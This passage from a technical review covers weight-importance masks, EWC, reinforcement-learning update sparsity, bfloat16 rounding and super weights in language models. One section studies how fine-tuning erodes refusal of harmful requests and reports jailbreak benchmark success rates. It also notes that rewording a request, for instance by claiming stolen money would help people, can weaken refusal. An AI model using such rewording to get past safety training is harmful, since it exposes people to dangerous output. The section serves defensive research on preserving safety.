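The fixed mask achieved 75% to 82% of the reduction, so a list of important weights made at the start was still useful at the end, even if the set had changed by then.

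Llama 3 scored 7.98 with a new mask every 500 steps, slightly better than with one every 100 steps (7.92) or every 2,000 (7.89). Lin and colleagues suggest that updating too often hurts because weights near the cut-off switch in and out of the mask. If they are right, part of the turnover is noise that a repeatability check would reveal.

The experiment did not compare either mask with a randomly chosen 1% of the weights. It therefore shows that an updated mask works better than a fixed one, but not how much of the benefit depends on choosing the right weights.

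### Elastic weight consolidation

A mask either freezes a weight or leaves it free. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead makes important weights harder to move. When training on a new task, it minimises

new-task loss + λ Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where wᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of the old task, Fᵢ is its Fisher score on that task, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Each weight behaves as if a spring held it to its old value, with a stiffer spring for a more important weight.

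Suppose that weights A and B both have the value 1 after the old task, and that the new task would prefer a value of 3 for each. Let the new-task loss be ½(w − 3)² for each weight, and let λ be 0.5. The best compromise is then

w = (3 + F) / (1 + F).

If weight A has a Fisher score of 9, it moves only to 1.2, while weight B, with a score of 0.1, moves to 2.82. A mask is the extreme case because it holds the selected weights completely fixed and lets the rest move freely.

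EWC usually calculates the Fisher score F once, at the end of the old task. The score approximates the curvature of the loss at that point, but the curvature can change as the weights move. EWC lets the important weights move a little but, like a fixed mask, assumes that their importance stays the same.

The importance scores can be unreliable even at the start. Peire, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Affect and Effect*, point out that the scores approximate the curvature well only under conditions that rarely hold, such as a good fit to the data and full convergence. Because gradients that vary between examples also raise the Fisher score, EWC may protect the weights most sensitive to noise.

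Over a long series of tasks, standard EWC also makes new learning harder. It adds each task's Fisher scores to the previous total, so the penalty for changing the weights only grows, and eventually the model can hardly learn anything new. A version called online EWC gradually shrinks the older scores, though never to zero.

Peire and colleagues tested EWC and two similar methods on networks that recognise emotions from recordings of brain activity, treating each person as a new task. The methods reduced forgetting of earlier people but made the networks substantially worse at learning the current person. None significantly improved accuracy on people the network had not yet seen. Brain recordings are noisy and differ greatly between people, so this is a hard case, and language models may fare better. But Lin and colleagues found the same conflict in Llama 3, where freezing a fixed 5% of the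 weights gave an average score of 7.12, lower than with no freezing.

### How a behaviour can fail around a frozen weight

Even a perfect list of important weights may not be enough to protect a behaviour, because the effect of a weight depends on the weights around it. Suppose a signal passes through weight u and then weight v, and a behaviour works only if u × v = 1. The old-task loss is ½(uv − 1)², and training has ended with u = 2 and v = 0.5.

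The curvature is v² = 0.25 along u and u² = 4 along v. By this measure v is 16 times as important as u, so we freeze v. Fine-tuning on a new task then lowers u from 2 to 1. The product uv falls from 1 to 0.5, so the behaviour weakens even though v has not changed.

The low score for u was correct for small changes, since a change in u must be four times as large as a change in v to do the same damage. But fine-tuning can make large changes to a single unfrozen weight, or small changes to millions of them, and a mask does not limit the combined effect of these changes.

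Importance can also move between the two weights without affecting the behaviour. If both are free to change and training takes them to u = 0.5 and v = 2, the product is still 1, but the curvature is now 4 for u and 0.25 for v. A mask of the top weight would therefore switch from v to u. So the important subset and the behaviour can each change without the other.

### Freezing weights to keep a model safe

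Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests even when the new training data are harmless, so safety is a natural test for freezing. In an early test, Wei, Huang and colleagues found that freezing the weights most important to safety hardly helped once fine-tuning used 50 or 100 examples (*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, 2024). *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites other work with the same result. This may be because training builds new routes around the frozen weights.

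Qi and colleagues got much better results with a different score and a much larger frozen share. A separate judge model rates how likely each of the model's answers to harmful requests is to be safe. If S is the average rating, a weight's score is

ESI = σ × |∂S/∂w|,

where ESI stands for expected safety impact and σ, a standard deviation, estimates how far the weight is likely to move during fine-tuning. SNIP uses the weight's own size in place of σ, so it gives a low score to any weight close to zero, even if a small change to that weight would affect safety.

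The gradient of S is hard to calculate because a model writes by choosing one token at a time, and choosing a token isn't differentiable. Qi and colleagues replace each choice with a smooth blend of possible tokens, which lets the gradient pass from the judge back to the model. The resulting scores identified sensitive weights better than SNIP did. In Llama 3 8B, adding noise to SNIP's top 1% of weights raised the success rate of harmful requests to 37.6%, while adding noise to the weights Qi and colleagues selected raised it to 59.1%.

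To protect safety, they trained only the 10% of weights with the lowest scores and froze the rest. For comparison, they trained a random 10%. These are the success rates of harmful requests on the HarmBench benchmark after training on school mathematics:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After training a random 10% | After training the lowest-scoring 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15.0% | 26.1% | 15.6% |
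| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 43.4% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.0% | 23.7% | 13.1% |

The protection did not impair learning. Llama 3's accuracy in mathematics rose from 71.1% to 78.0% with the lowest-scoring weights and to 77.8% with random ones. Training on news classification and medical questions gave similar results. On WildJailbreak, a benchmark that disguises harmful requests, attack success rates rose by 1.7 to 2.0 percentage points with the lowest-scoring weights and by 15.3 to 17.8 with random ones. The abstract's claim that safety worsened by less than 1% is therefore a little too strong, but the increase was consistently much smaller than with random weights.

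So it matters which weights fine-tuning is allowed to change. The experiment froze 90% of the model, so it does not show that freezing a small important subset is enough. Qi and colleagues describe their method as freezing the most critical weights and training the rest. That could mean freezing 1% and training 99%, but they did not report that version. In the example with u and v, freezing only 1% would leave u free to move. Training only the lowest-scoring 10% of the network's weights freezes both, unless u is in that 10%.

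The difference from the earlier failures could be because Wei and colleagues used an older model, a different score and general instructions as training data. Learning to follow all kinds of instructions may conflict with refusal more directly than learning to solve mathematics problems. Testing both scores on the same model, with the same data and the same share of weights frozen, would make the attempts easier to compare.

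Qi and colleagues also did not rescore the weights after fine-tuning. The behaviour survived, but the frozen weights may no longer be the ones that matter most for it, because changes in the trainable weights could have changed the frozen weights' gradients.

Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim propose that safety training mostly teaches a model to choose between answering and refusing, and that the model makes this choice at the start of its response (NC State, *Researchers Pioneer New Technique to Stop LLMs from Giving Users Unsafe Responses*, 2026). They sorted a network's units into four types: critical to safety, critical to general usefulness, involved in both, and redundant. Freezing certain safety-critical units during fine-tuning let models keep their safety while learning new tasks.

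If refusal depends on one early choice, a small set of neurons could plausibly control it, and freezing them would make sense. But the hypothesis also implies that rewording a request can weaken refusal. According to Li, a model that refuses to explain how to steal money may be more likely to answer if the user adds that the money would help people. Freezing can preserve the original model's safety, but it also preserves this weakness. The frozen neurons also still take their input from earlier layers, and if those layers change, the neurons may no longer respond to dangerous requests as they did before.

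All these methods depend on a reliable search. Li and colleagues found that the set varies with the harmful requests used as probe data, so a mask from one collection of requests may leave weights free that another would have frozen. It is safer to run several searches and freeze every weight that ranks high in any of them. Freezing only the weights that appear in most of the searches would leave even more weights free.

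### When a random choice forgets less

Most experiments on protecting weights lack a fair random control. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind Wanda, built one for LoRA in *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting*. Their mask marks the weights that may change, not the ones that are frozen.

LoRA adds the product of two small matrices, B × A, to each of the model's own matrices. B normally starts at zero, so that the product is zero and the model is unchanged at first. This has an awkward consequence for scoring. The gradient for A is

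∂L/∂A = α Bᵀ × ∂L/∂W,

where W is the combined matrix and α is a constant. While B is zero, so is every gradient in A, and a mask of the largest gradients contains weights from B only. A random mask would normally include weights from both matrices. If the two masks give different results, the cause may be the choice of matrix and not the choice of weights within it. (SNIP would fail completely here, because every weight in B is zero and every gradient in A is zero, so all the products are zero.)

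Sun and colleagues therefore drew both masks from B, each with 1,651,508 weights, or 10% of the available matrix entries. One mask contained the weights with the largest average gradients on 64 general instructions, and the other contained weights chosen at random. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming, medicine, law, mathematics and creative writing, in that order. They then measured how much the loss on each of the first four tasks had risen since the model learned it.

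The average rise was 0.449 with the gradient mask and 0.294 with the random one. The random mask did better with all seven seeds, and with all four seeds on another model, Phi-2. About 80% of the difference on the Qwen model came from medicine, and law showed no reliable difference.

With the gradient mask, the model learned every task better at first and then forgot more. Many tasks may use the weights that have large gradients on general instructions, so changing those weights for a new task does more damage to old ones. If so, the result indirectly supports freezing them. The gradient mask could also simply have allowed larger changes to the model. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it never froze the high-gradient weights while training the others.

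Learning less to begin with explains only part of the random mask's advantage, because its final loss on the first four tasks was also lower, by 0.081 on average and with six of the seven seeds. The accuracy results were inconclusive. On medicine and law, the two tasks where Sun and colleagues could score accuracy reliably, the gradient mask retained 0.94 percentage points more, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.91 to 4.80. In a single run with the tasks in reverse order, forgetting fell to about a quarter of its usual level with every mask, a much bigger change than any difference between masks.

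Sun and colleagues also chose a gradient mask using examples from the five tasks instead of general instructions. This larger mask had a Jaccard overlap of 0.585 with the corresponding mask from general instructions. They describe this as a change in 42% of the selected weights, the same misreading as before. Because the two masks are the same size, they share 74% of their weights and only 26% changed. Forgetting was nearly the same with both masks, at 0.495 and 0.491, in the one seed they tried.

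In that comparison, the model had not yet been fine-tuned, and changing the probe data alone replaced about a quarter of the mask. That figure doesn't carry over directly to Lin and colleagues' masks, which were sparser and covered a full model's own weights, but it shows why the 38% turnover needs a baseline measured without fine-tuning.

### An experiment that would settle more

To measure drift in one behaviour, we need to train with nothing frozen and keep the probe data the same. For example, we could fine-tune a model on programming and score its weights on the same mathematics problems at every checkpoint. If the mathematics masks still agree as closely as two masks from the original model do, the subset important for mathematics has lasted, even if the weights that matter for programming are different.

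Testing whether freezing protects a behaviour requires at least three versions of the same fine-tuning run: one with nothing frozen, one with the important 1% of weights frozen, and one with a random 1% frozen. The random set should contain the same number of weights from each matrix as the important set.

We should compare the three versions when they have learned the new task equally well, not after the same number of steps. Freezing weights may slow learning, and a model that has changed less will usually have forgotten less. If freezing the important 1% then protects the behaviour better than freezing the random 1%, the choice of weights matters. Scoring every weight again for the old behaviour would show whether the frozen weights are still the important ones.

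## Reinforcement learning: do separate runs change the same weights?

Studies of reinforcement learning mostly compare update masks, which show which weights changed but not which ones drive behaviour. Separate runs from the same starting model change the same weights more often than expected by chance, but some of this overlap may come from how computers round numbers.

In a typical run, the model writes several answers to each question, a program checks them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Some of these studies also count methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) as reinforcement learning. These methods learn from a fixed collection of better and worse answers.

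### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten published models with their starting versions. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had not changed. These are six of the ten:

| Model | Method | Answers used in training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GRPO | The model's own, written during training | 68.5% |
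| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | The model's own, written during training | 77.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | Fixed collection | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | The model's own, written during training | 86.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | Fixed collection | 95.2% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | Fixed collection | 96.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning changed a similar share of the weights in nearly every matrix, rather than concentrating its changes in a few layers. The exception was layer normalisation, a step that rescales the signals between layers, where the weights hardly changed.

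Mukherjee and colleagues also measured the rank of the changes, which is the number of independent patterns needed to build them. It was 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum, and they conclude that the changed weights, though few, span almost everything a matrix can represent. But a rank this high tells us little about what the model learned, because random noise has nearly full rank too. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) reports 99.6% for pure noise with a similar number of changed weights. In the reinforcement learning stage of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, only 3% of the patterns were stronger than rounding errors alone could produce.

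The kind of training data seems to matter more than the training method. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on data unlike the model's own output left only about 7% unchanged. Removing two common devices that keep the model close to its starting point made almost no difference (68.8% unchanged without them, 69.8% with). Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a model needs little change to learn from text to which it already assigns high probability. That is plausible, but several of these comparisons rely on published models, which can also differ in the size and number of their training steps.

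### Training only the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether training only the changed weights is enough to match full training. They returned to the starting model and repeated the training with every other weight frozen. Average accuracy was slightly higher than with full training, at 41.9% rather than 40.3% with DPO and 72.2% rather than 69.8% with PRIME.

They also report that the two versions ended up nearly identical. With DPO, 94.0% of the weights agreed to within 0.00001, and with PRIME 90.5% did. Most of this agreement is automatic, because weights outside the subset hardly moved in the full run and could not move in the restricted one. With PRIME, the 9.5% of weights that disagreed must therefore all be in the subset, which contained 20% to 23% of the weights. So more than 40% of the weights in the subset ended up with different values in the two versions.

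With a tolerance of 0.0001, all the weights matched. This is a weak test if the weights hardly moved during training. Adam, the usual training algorithm, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. At a learning rate of 0.000001, typical for reinforcement learning, a weight would need about 100 steps in the same direction to move by 0.0001. To interpret the result, we would need to know how many weights were still within 0.0001 of their starting values after full training.

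The experiment also lacked a random control. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, later trained random subsets of the weights in small Qwen models on mathematics and on sorting names alphabetically. They drew 20 random masks, each selecting 1% of the weights. For nearly every mask, training only the selected weights matched or beat training all of them. The masks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.005, as expected by chance. Accuracy fell sharply only when they trained 0.01% of the weights or fewer.

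Many different subsets can therefore learn these tasks, so the success of the changed subset does not show that its weights are special. The random subsets did need a learning rate 100 times higher, which let each weight move much further than in full training. Adewuyi and colleagues tested only accuracy, not whether the random subsets led to the same final model as full training.

### How much two runs overlap

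Mukherjee and colleagues then compared the update masks of separate runs. They changed only the seed, then only the data, and finally the seed, data and algorithm together. The last column below uses the earlier chance correction, based on the smaller mask of each pair, where 0 is chance and 1 is the highest possible overlap.

| What differed | Run 1's changes also in run 2 (chance) | Run 2's changes also in run 1 (chance) | Corrected overlap |
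|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 60.5% (36.7%) | 60.6% (36.7%) | 0.38 |
| Data | 26.7% (14.6%) | 67.1% (36.7%) | 0.48 |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% (23.0%) | 33.2% (12.9%) | 0.47 |

The two figures for different data are far apart because one run changed 36.7% of the weights and the other only 14.6%.

All the overlaps are clearly above chance, but the corrected overlap between two seeds is 0.38, so separate runs can still differ a lot in which weights they change.

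The runs that differed only in their seed have the lowest corrected overlap, which is odd because they should be the most alike. One possible reason is that a run that changes few weights mostly changes the ones that change easily, and a run that changes more weights will change many of these too. The last row also comes from a different starting model. Each row describes a single pair of runs, so the differences between rows may not mean much.

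*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025) also reports an overlap of around 60% between seeds, but gives the chance level as about 20%. The correct chance level for that comparison is 36.7%, the share of weights that each run changed. The paper repeats figures from Mukherjee and colleagues, so it is not an independent replication.

### What rounding hides

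Developers commonly store language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Only seven of the bits record a weight's finer digits, and the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Near 0.01, the gap is about 0.00006. During training, the software usually adds updates to a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, then rounds the result to get the bfloat16 copy that the model runs on.

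As *Draw Once* (2026) points out, a model that starts from a bfloat16 checkpoint has every weight exactly on one of the allowed values. A stored weight therefore stays the same until its updates add up to more than half a gap. If each update is 0.000001 and they all go in the same direction, this takes:

| Size of the weight | Gap to the next stored value | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00049 | 245 |
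| 0.01 | 0.000061 | 31 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 4 |

A weight of 0.1 can receive 200 such updates and still look untouched, while a weight of 0.001 changes almost at once.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured the effect in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. They looked at the same kind of training step in four number formats:

| Format | Weights that changed in one step |
|---|---|
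| 32-bit | 99.5% |
| float16 | 2.4% |
| bfloat16 | 0.6% |
| 8-bit | 0.07% |

Reinforcement learning changes almost every weight, but very few of the stored values. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of the weights in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models had a nonzero gradient at each step, while about 99% of the stored values stayed the same. Mukherjee and colleagues describe roughly 70% of the weights in a PRIME run as untouched, which can therefore be true only of the stored copy.

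Rounding may also partly explain why the same weights keep changing within a single run. Hu and colleagues found that, by the tenth step, 72% to 77% of the weights that changed had already changed in an earlier step. If the changes were random, that share would be at most about 6%, because each step changes only 0.6% of the weights. The researchers see this as a persistent set of active weights. But a weight close to the boundary between two stored values can cross it repeatedly with tiny movements, whether or not that weight matters to the model's behaviour.

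Supervised fine-tuning can look sparse for the same reason. Altaf's first experiments, which included supervised fine-tuning, kept no 32-bit copy of the weights, and 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. When Altaf repeated the runs with 32-bit weights, only about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same. A sparse update mask is therefore not a reliable sign of reinforcement learning.

Another problem is that Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. This tolerance misses no changes in weights above about 0.002, because neighbouring bfloat16 values in that range are more than 0.00001 apart. But it misses real changes in smaller weights. For example, a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 would count as unchanged.

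*Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same tolerance on two models that another study measured without one. For DeepScaleR, a mathematics model, 77.4% of weights were unchanged with the tolerance and 53.8% without it. For DeepCoder, a programming model, the shares were 70.3% and 45.5%. With the tolerance, about half of the weights that had changed in each model counted as unchanged.

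### Why some regions change more than others

The exact measurements come from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*. They count a weight as unchanged if

|new − old| ≤ 0.001 × the larger of |new| and |old|.

Neighbouring bfloat16 values differ by at least about 0.4%, so two stored weights pass this test only if they are identical. By this measure, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8%. Reinforcement learning still changed a smaller share of the weights than supervised fine-tuning did, but often a much larger share than earlier figures suggested. The two lowest values for reinforcement learning, 36.3% and 38.4%, come from two versions of the same long-trained model.

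Zhu and colleagues also compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on different data and with different methods. In one transformer block, the average Jaccard overlap of their update masks was 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix. Chance would give 0.37 to 0.47, because each run changed about half of the weights or more. If we treat the masks as equal in size, about 71% to 75% of each was shared, compared with 54% to 64% by chance. Corrected for chance, the overlap is 0.30 to 0.37, close to the 0.38 that Mukherjee and colleagues' figures give for two seeds. This overlap is moderate, although Zhu and colleagues call the masks highly consistent.

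The shared changes lie in stripes along certain rows or columns of the weight matrices. These stripes appear early in training and stay in place as more weights change. Zhu and colleagues explain this pattern in three steps, which they call gates.

First, each step of reinforcement learning can change the model's answers only a little. They measure this change with the KL divergence, which is larger the more two models' output probabilities differ. If the divergence is at most K, the length of the update is at most approximately

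√(2K / μ),

where μ is the lowest curvature among the directions in which the weights move. Curvature here means how quickly the model's output probabilities change as the weights move.

Second, this limit allows longer steps where the curvature is low. With K = 0.005, an update can be up to 0.1 long if μ is 1, but up to 1 long if μ is 0.01. Zhu and colleagues argue that training therefore moves the model mainly in directions that leave its strongest existing patterns intact. These directions depend on the pretrained model, so separate runs tend to change weights in the same regions.

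Third, bfloat16 rounding hides small weight changes outside the preferred regions. On this account, rounding makes the preference visible as sparsity but does not cause it.

To test the explanation, they rotated or reordered some of the weights in two layers of a Qwen model without changing what the model computed. They then trained the altered model and compared its update mask with the mask from an unaltered model. The overlap fell to chance in the altered layers and stayed high in the others. This is convincing evidence that the overlap comes from the starting weights. But rotating and reordering both change the size of the weight at a given position, so the experiment can't separate the effect of curvature from the effect of rounding.

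The size of the weights could account for much of the overlap. Suppose half the weights in a model are small and change visibly in 64% of runs, while the other half are large and change in only 10%. Each run then changes 37% of the weights. Even if two runs have nothing else in common, they will share about 57% of their changes:

(0.5 × 0.64² + 0.5 × 0.10²) / 0.37 = 0.57.

This is close to the 60.5% that Mukherjee and colleagues measured for two seeds, at almost the same density.

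The rates in this example are illustrative, but they show why a fair baseline should match the weights by size as well as layer.

Zhu and colleagues also looked at weights that probably do matter. They approximated each matrix by its strongest patterns and called the largest entries of the result the principal weights. Earlier work had found that disturbing these weights badly damages a model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning changed the stored values of the principal weights less often than chance predicts, and those of the smallest weights more often. Rounding could again be part of the reason, because principal weights are often large, and large weights need bigger updates before their stored values change.

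A weight can keep its value and still change in importance, as the example with weights u and v showed, so someone would have to score these weights again after reinforcement learning. Training with 32-bit weights and marking only the largest changes would show how much of the overlap remains without rounding.

### Same positions, different directions

An update mask records where the weights changed, but not whether they went up or down. To compare directions, we can list all the changes from each run and calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists, a and b:

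cosine = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖).

The cosine similarity between two weight updates is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Wu and colleagues found values close to 0 in nearly every layer for two pairs of models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. They conclude that separate runs find different shortcuts that lie far apart.

This can be true even though the masks overlap. Suppose one run changes four weights by +1, +1, 0 and 0, and another changes them by +1, −1, 0 and 0. The masks are identical, but the cosine similarity is 0 because the agreement on the first weight cancels the disagreement on the second.

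In Wu and colleagues' figures, training changed 14.3% of the weights in one seven-billion-parameter model and 23.3% in another. The two sets shared 11.5% of all weights, compared with 3.3% expected by chance, so about 81% of the smaller set was also in the larger one. But nearly half of the shared weights moved in opposite directions. If all the changes were the same size, the cosine similarity between the two runs' changes would be only about 0.02, despite the overlap.

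DeepScaleR and DeepCoder are an exception. Training changed the same 18.5% of all weights in both models, and only about a tenth of those moved in opposite directions. The two models may have shared part of their training after the base model, which would explain the close agreement, but this is a guess. Both are among the five models that Zhu and colleagues compared, so any such shared training would have raised the average overlap in that comparison too.

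*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* offers a reason why reinforcement learning on different tasks might push the weights in unrelated directions. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) assumes that the gradient for each answer is the sum of a part μ that all answers share and a part ε that is specific to the answer. Supervised fine-tuning averages the gradients, so μ remains. Reinforcement learning weights each answer by how much better or worse it is than the others in its group, and these weights add up to zero. With two right answers weighted +1 and two wrong ones weighted −1, the total is

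(μ + ε₁) + (μ + ε₂) − (μ + ε₃) − (μ + ε₄) = ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₃ − ε₄.

The shared part cancels completely here, but it will cancel less completely in practice because real answers won't share exactly the same μ. Still, *ACLArena* (2026) reports a result that fits. It trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on four kinds of task in turn, and the weight changes from the separate stages had cosine similarities between −0.004 and 0.004.

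The starting model may therefore largely determine which stored weights change, through the weights' size and the strength of the signals they receive. The training examples may determine the direction of the changes. This would explain both findings, but no experiment here tests it directly.

Updates can also point in different directions yet have similar effects on the model. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) trained LoRA matrices twice with the same objective and different seeds. The cosine similarity of the two updates was 0.07 to 0.36, yet blending them produced no barrier in loss. The random starting values of the LoRA matrices caused much of the difference in direction.

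Evidence from combining models is mixed. When Wu and colleagues averaged the weights of their two seven-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning, accuracy on school mathematics was 82.4%, lower than both the separate models' average of 89.1% and the starting model's 86.0%. Averaging two models from supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy from 86.5% to 94.2%. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the unrelated directions of the reinforcement learning updates.

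But *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) successfully combined five models that started from the same fine-tuned model and were then trained with reinforcement learning, one each on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and tool use. One combination method, which drops small weight changes and resolves conflicts in the direction of the rest, scored 81.2% on a mathematics competition, compared with 77.7% for the mathematics specialist. It also beat the tool-use specialist, 61.7% to 59.1%, but did worse than the programming specialist on one test, 60.8% to 65.0%. Plain averaging did clearly worse overall, perhaps because it shrinks each model's changes to a fifth. When Wu and colleagues tried the same combination method on their seven-billion-parameter pair, accuracy fell to 74.9%, so the method alone does not explain why one study succeeded and the other failed.

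## Single weights and channels with extreme values

The subsets in the earlier sections contained thousands or millions of weights, many of them barely above the cut-off. In many language models, a few weights are so far above the rest that almost any cut-off would include them. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that removing one such weight, which they call a super weight, can turn a model's output into gibberish. They list between one and six per model. Super weights seem to stay in the same positions after fine-tuning. But nearly everything the model does depends on them, so their stability is weak evidence that the weights behind one particular behaviour are stable too.

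### From one weight to a ruined output

In Llama-7B, the super weight is in row 3968, column 7003 of the down-projection matrix in layer 2 (counting from 0). The down-projection is the last step of a feed-forward layer, and it adds the layer's results to the stream of signals that runs through the whole network. For each token, this model's stream holds a list of 4,096 numbers, and each place in the list is a channel. (Cherilyn and Safaai used "channel" for a hidden unit inside the feed-forward layer, which is something else.)

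Yu and colleagues compared removing this weight with removing the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than the super weight:

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Super weight removed, its massive activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

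The massive activation in the last row is a very large value that the super weight produces in one channel of the stream. In most models, it appears at the first token, whatever the text.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced how such a value arises in Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model short sequences of random tokens and looked at the input to the second feed-forward layer. In one example, channel 894 was 8.8 at the first token, while every other channel was below 2 in magnitude. At the other four tokens, channel 894 was between −0.8 and 1.1.

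The feed-forward layer makes this difference much larger. Two matrices read the input separately and the layer multiplies their results, so if one channel dominates, the product grows with its square:

output ≈ d × g × u × x²,

where x is the value in the dominant channel, g and u are the weights that read it, and d is a weight in the down-projection. By this rule, a value of 8.8 gives about 73 times as much output as 1.03, the highest value at any other token in the example. Massive activations in this model reach about 400.

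To check that channel 894 was the cause, Mao and colleagues fed the layer random numbers and moved the largest one into that channel. This produced massive activations, but moving it into channel 0 or 1742 did not.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the massive activation persists because the outputs that later layers add to the stream are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller in the affected channels. In Llama 2 7B, the activation appears in the second of 32 layers and lasts until the 31st, which adds a value of the opposite sign and cancels it.

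In between, the massive activation makes the first token's state almost the same in every text once it has been rescaled. Each layer rescales a token's state to a standard length before using it. If the state is (300, 1, −2) in one text and (300, −1, 2) in another, dividing by the length gives about (1, 0.003, −0.007) and (1, −0.003, 0.007), which are nearly identical. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) confirms that the first token's state points in nearly the same direction for every input once the massive activation has begun.

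An attention head has to distribute all of its attention, even when no token contains useful information. Much of the spare attention goes to the first token, because every later token can attend to it and its constant state contributes little to the head's output. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

Without the super weight, Llama-7B puts far more probability on common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. When the weight is removed, the model's top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

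The massive activation explains only part of this damage. Yu and colleagues calculate that restoring it recovers about 42% of the lost accuracy. That figure may be too high, because two of the seven accuracies used to calculate it match the intact model's to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error. Without those two tests, the recovery is 31%.

Massive activations and attention sinks can also occur separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that changing how a model normalises its signals can suppress massive activations without removing attention sinks, and that training can suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text. In a pilot experiment, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) replaced the running sum across layers with a weighted selection. The average largest value fell from 97.9 to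 38.9, while the share of attention going to the sink rose slightly, from 0.183 to 0.202. A future model with a different design may therefore have attention sinks but no super weights to track.

### The same positions for different texts

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 random samples of Wikipedia text and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes in the down-projections for each sample. They recorded only 58 different weights in total. Nine of these appeared in every sample, and the next most common appeared in 63%.

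The same nine positions appear in all 1,000 sets because a wide gap separates them from the rest. The sets contain 58 distinct positions, so their IoU is 9/58, or 0.16. This value is low only because IoU falls as more sets are added.

However, a position can be consistent without being important. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, both in layer 1, whereas the nine consistent positions are spread over layers 1 to 12. Setting the two listed weights to zero raised perplexity from 13 to almost 48,000. Subramanian and colleagues do not report the effect of removing the other consistent positions.

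Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found similar consistency in mixture-of-experts models, which contain subnetworks called experts. They call an expert a super expert if its extreme output helps create the massive activations. Three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B are super experts, and they were the same three for web pages, Chinese exam questions, mathematics, code, and legal and medical texts.

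Removing these three experts raised perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86, and the attention sink lost roughly 90% of its attention. Some experts in the last layer also produce extreme outputs, but which ones do depends on the text. Removing three of them raised perplexity only to 8.71.

The measured damage depends on the test. When Su and colleagues removed ten super experts from DeepSeek-R1, perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, but average accuracy on hard reasoning and coding tests fell from 75.6% to 1.8%. Subramanian and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they removed two of OLMo-7B's super weights. Perplexity rose from 9.6 to about 42,000, while accuracy on easy science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Checking whether a weight still matters after fine-tuning therefore requires more than one kind of test.

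### Base models and their tuned versions

Yu and colleagues also found super weights in the tuned models Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-chat, at the same coordinates as in the base models. Su and colleagues later found a super weight at one of Llama 2 7B's coordinates, row 2533 and column 7890, in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model derived from Llama 2 that also accepts images. They list a second super weight in the same column, which Yu and colleagues do not list for Llama 2. It may be new, or Yu and colleagues may have stopped searching before finding it.

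The super experts were just as stable:

| Model | Versions compared | Super experts in every version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Base and three tuned releases | Layer 1, expert 68; layer 2, expert 92; layer 3, expert 82 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Base and chat | Layer 3, expert 54; layer 4, expert 38 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Base and instruction-tuned | Layer 1, expert 3 |

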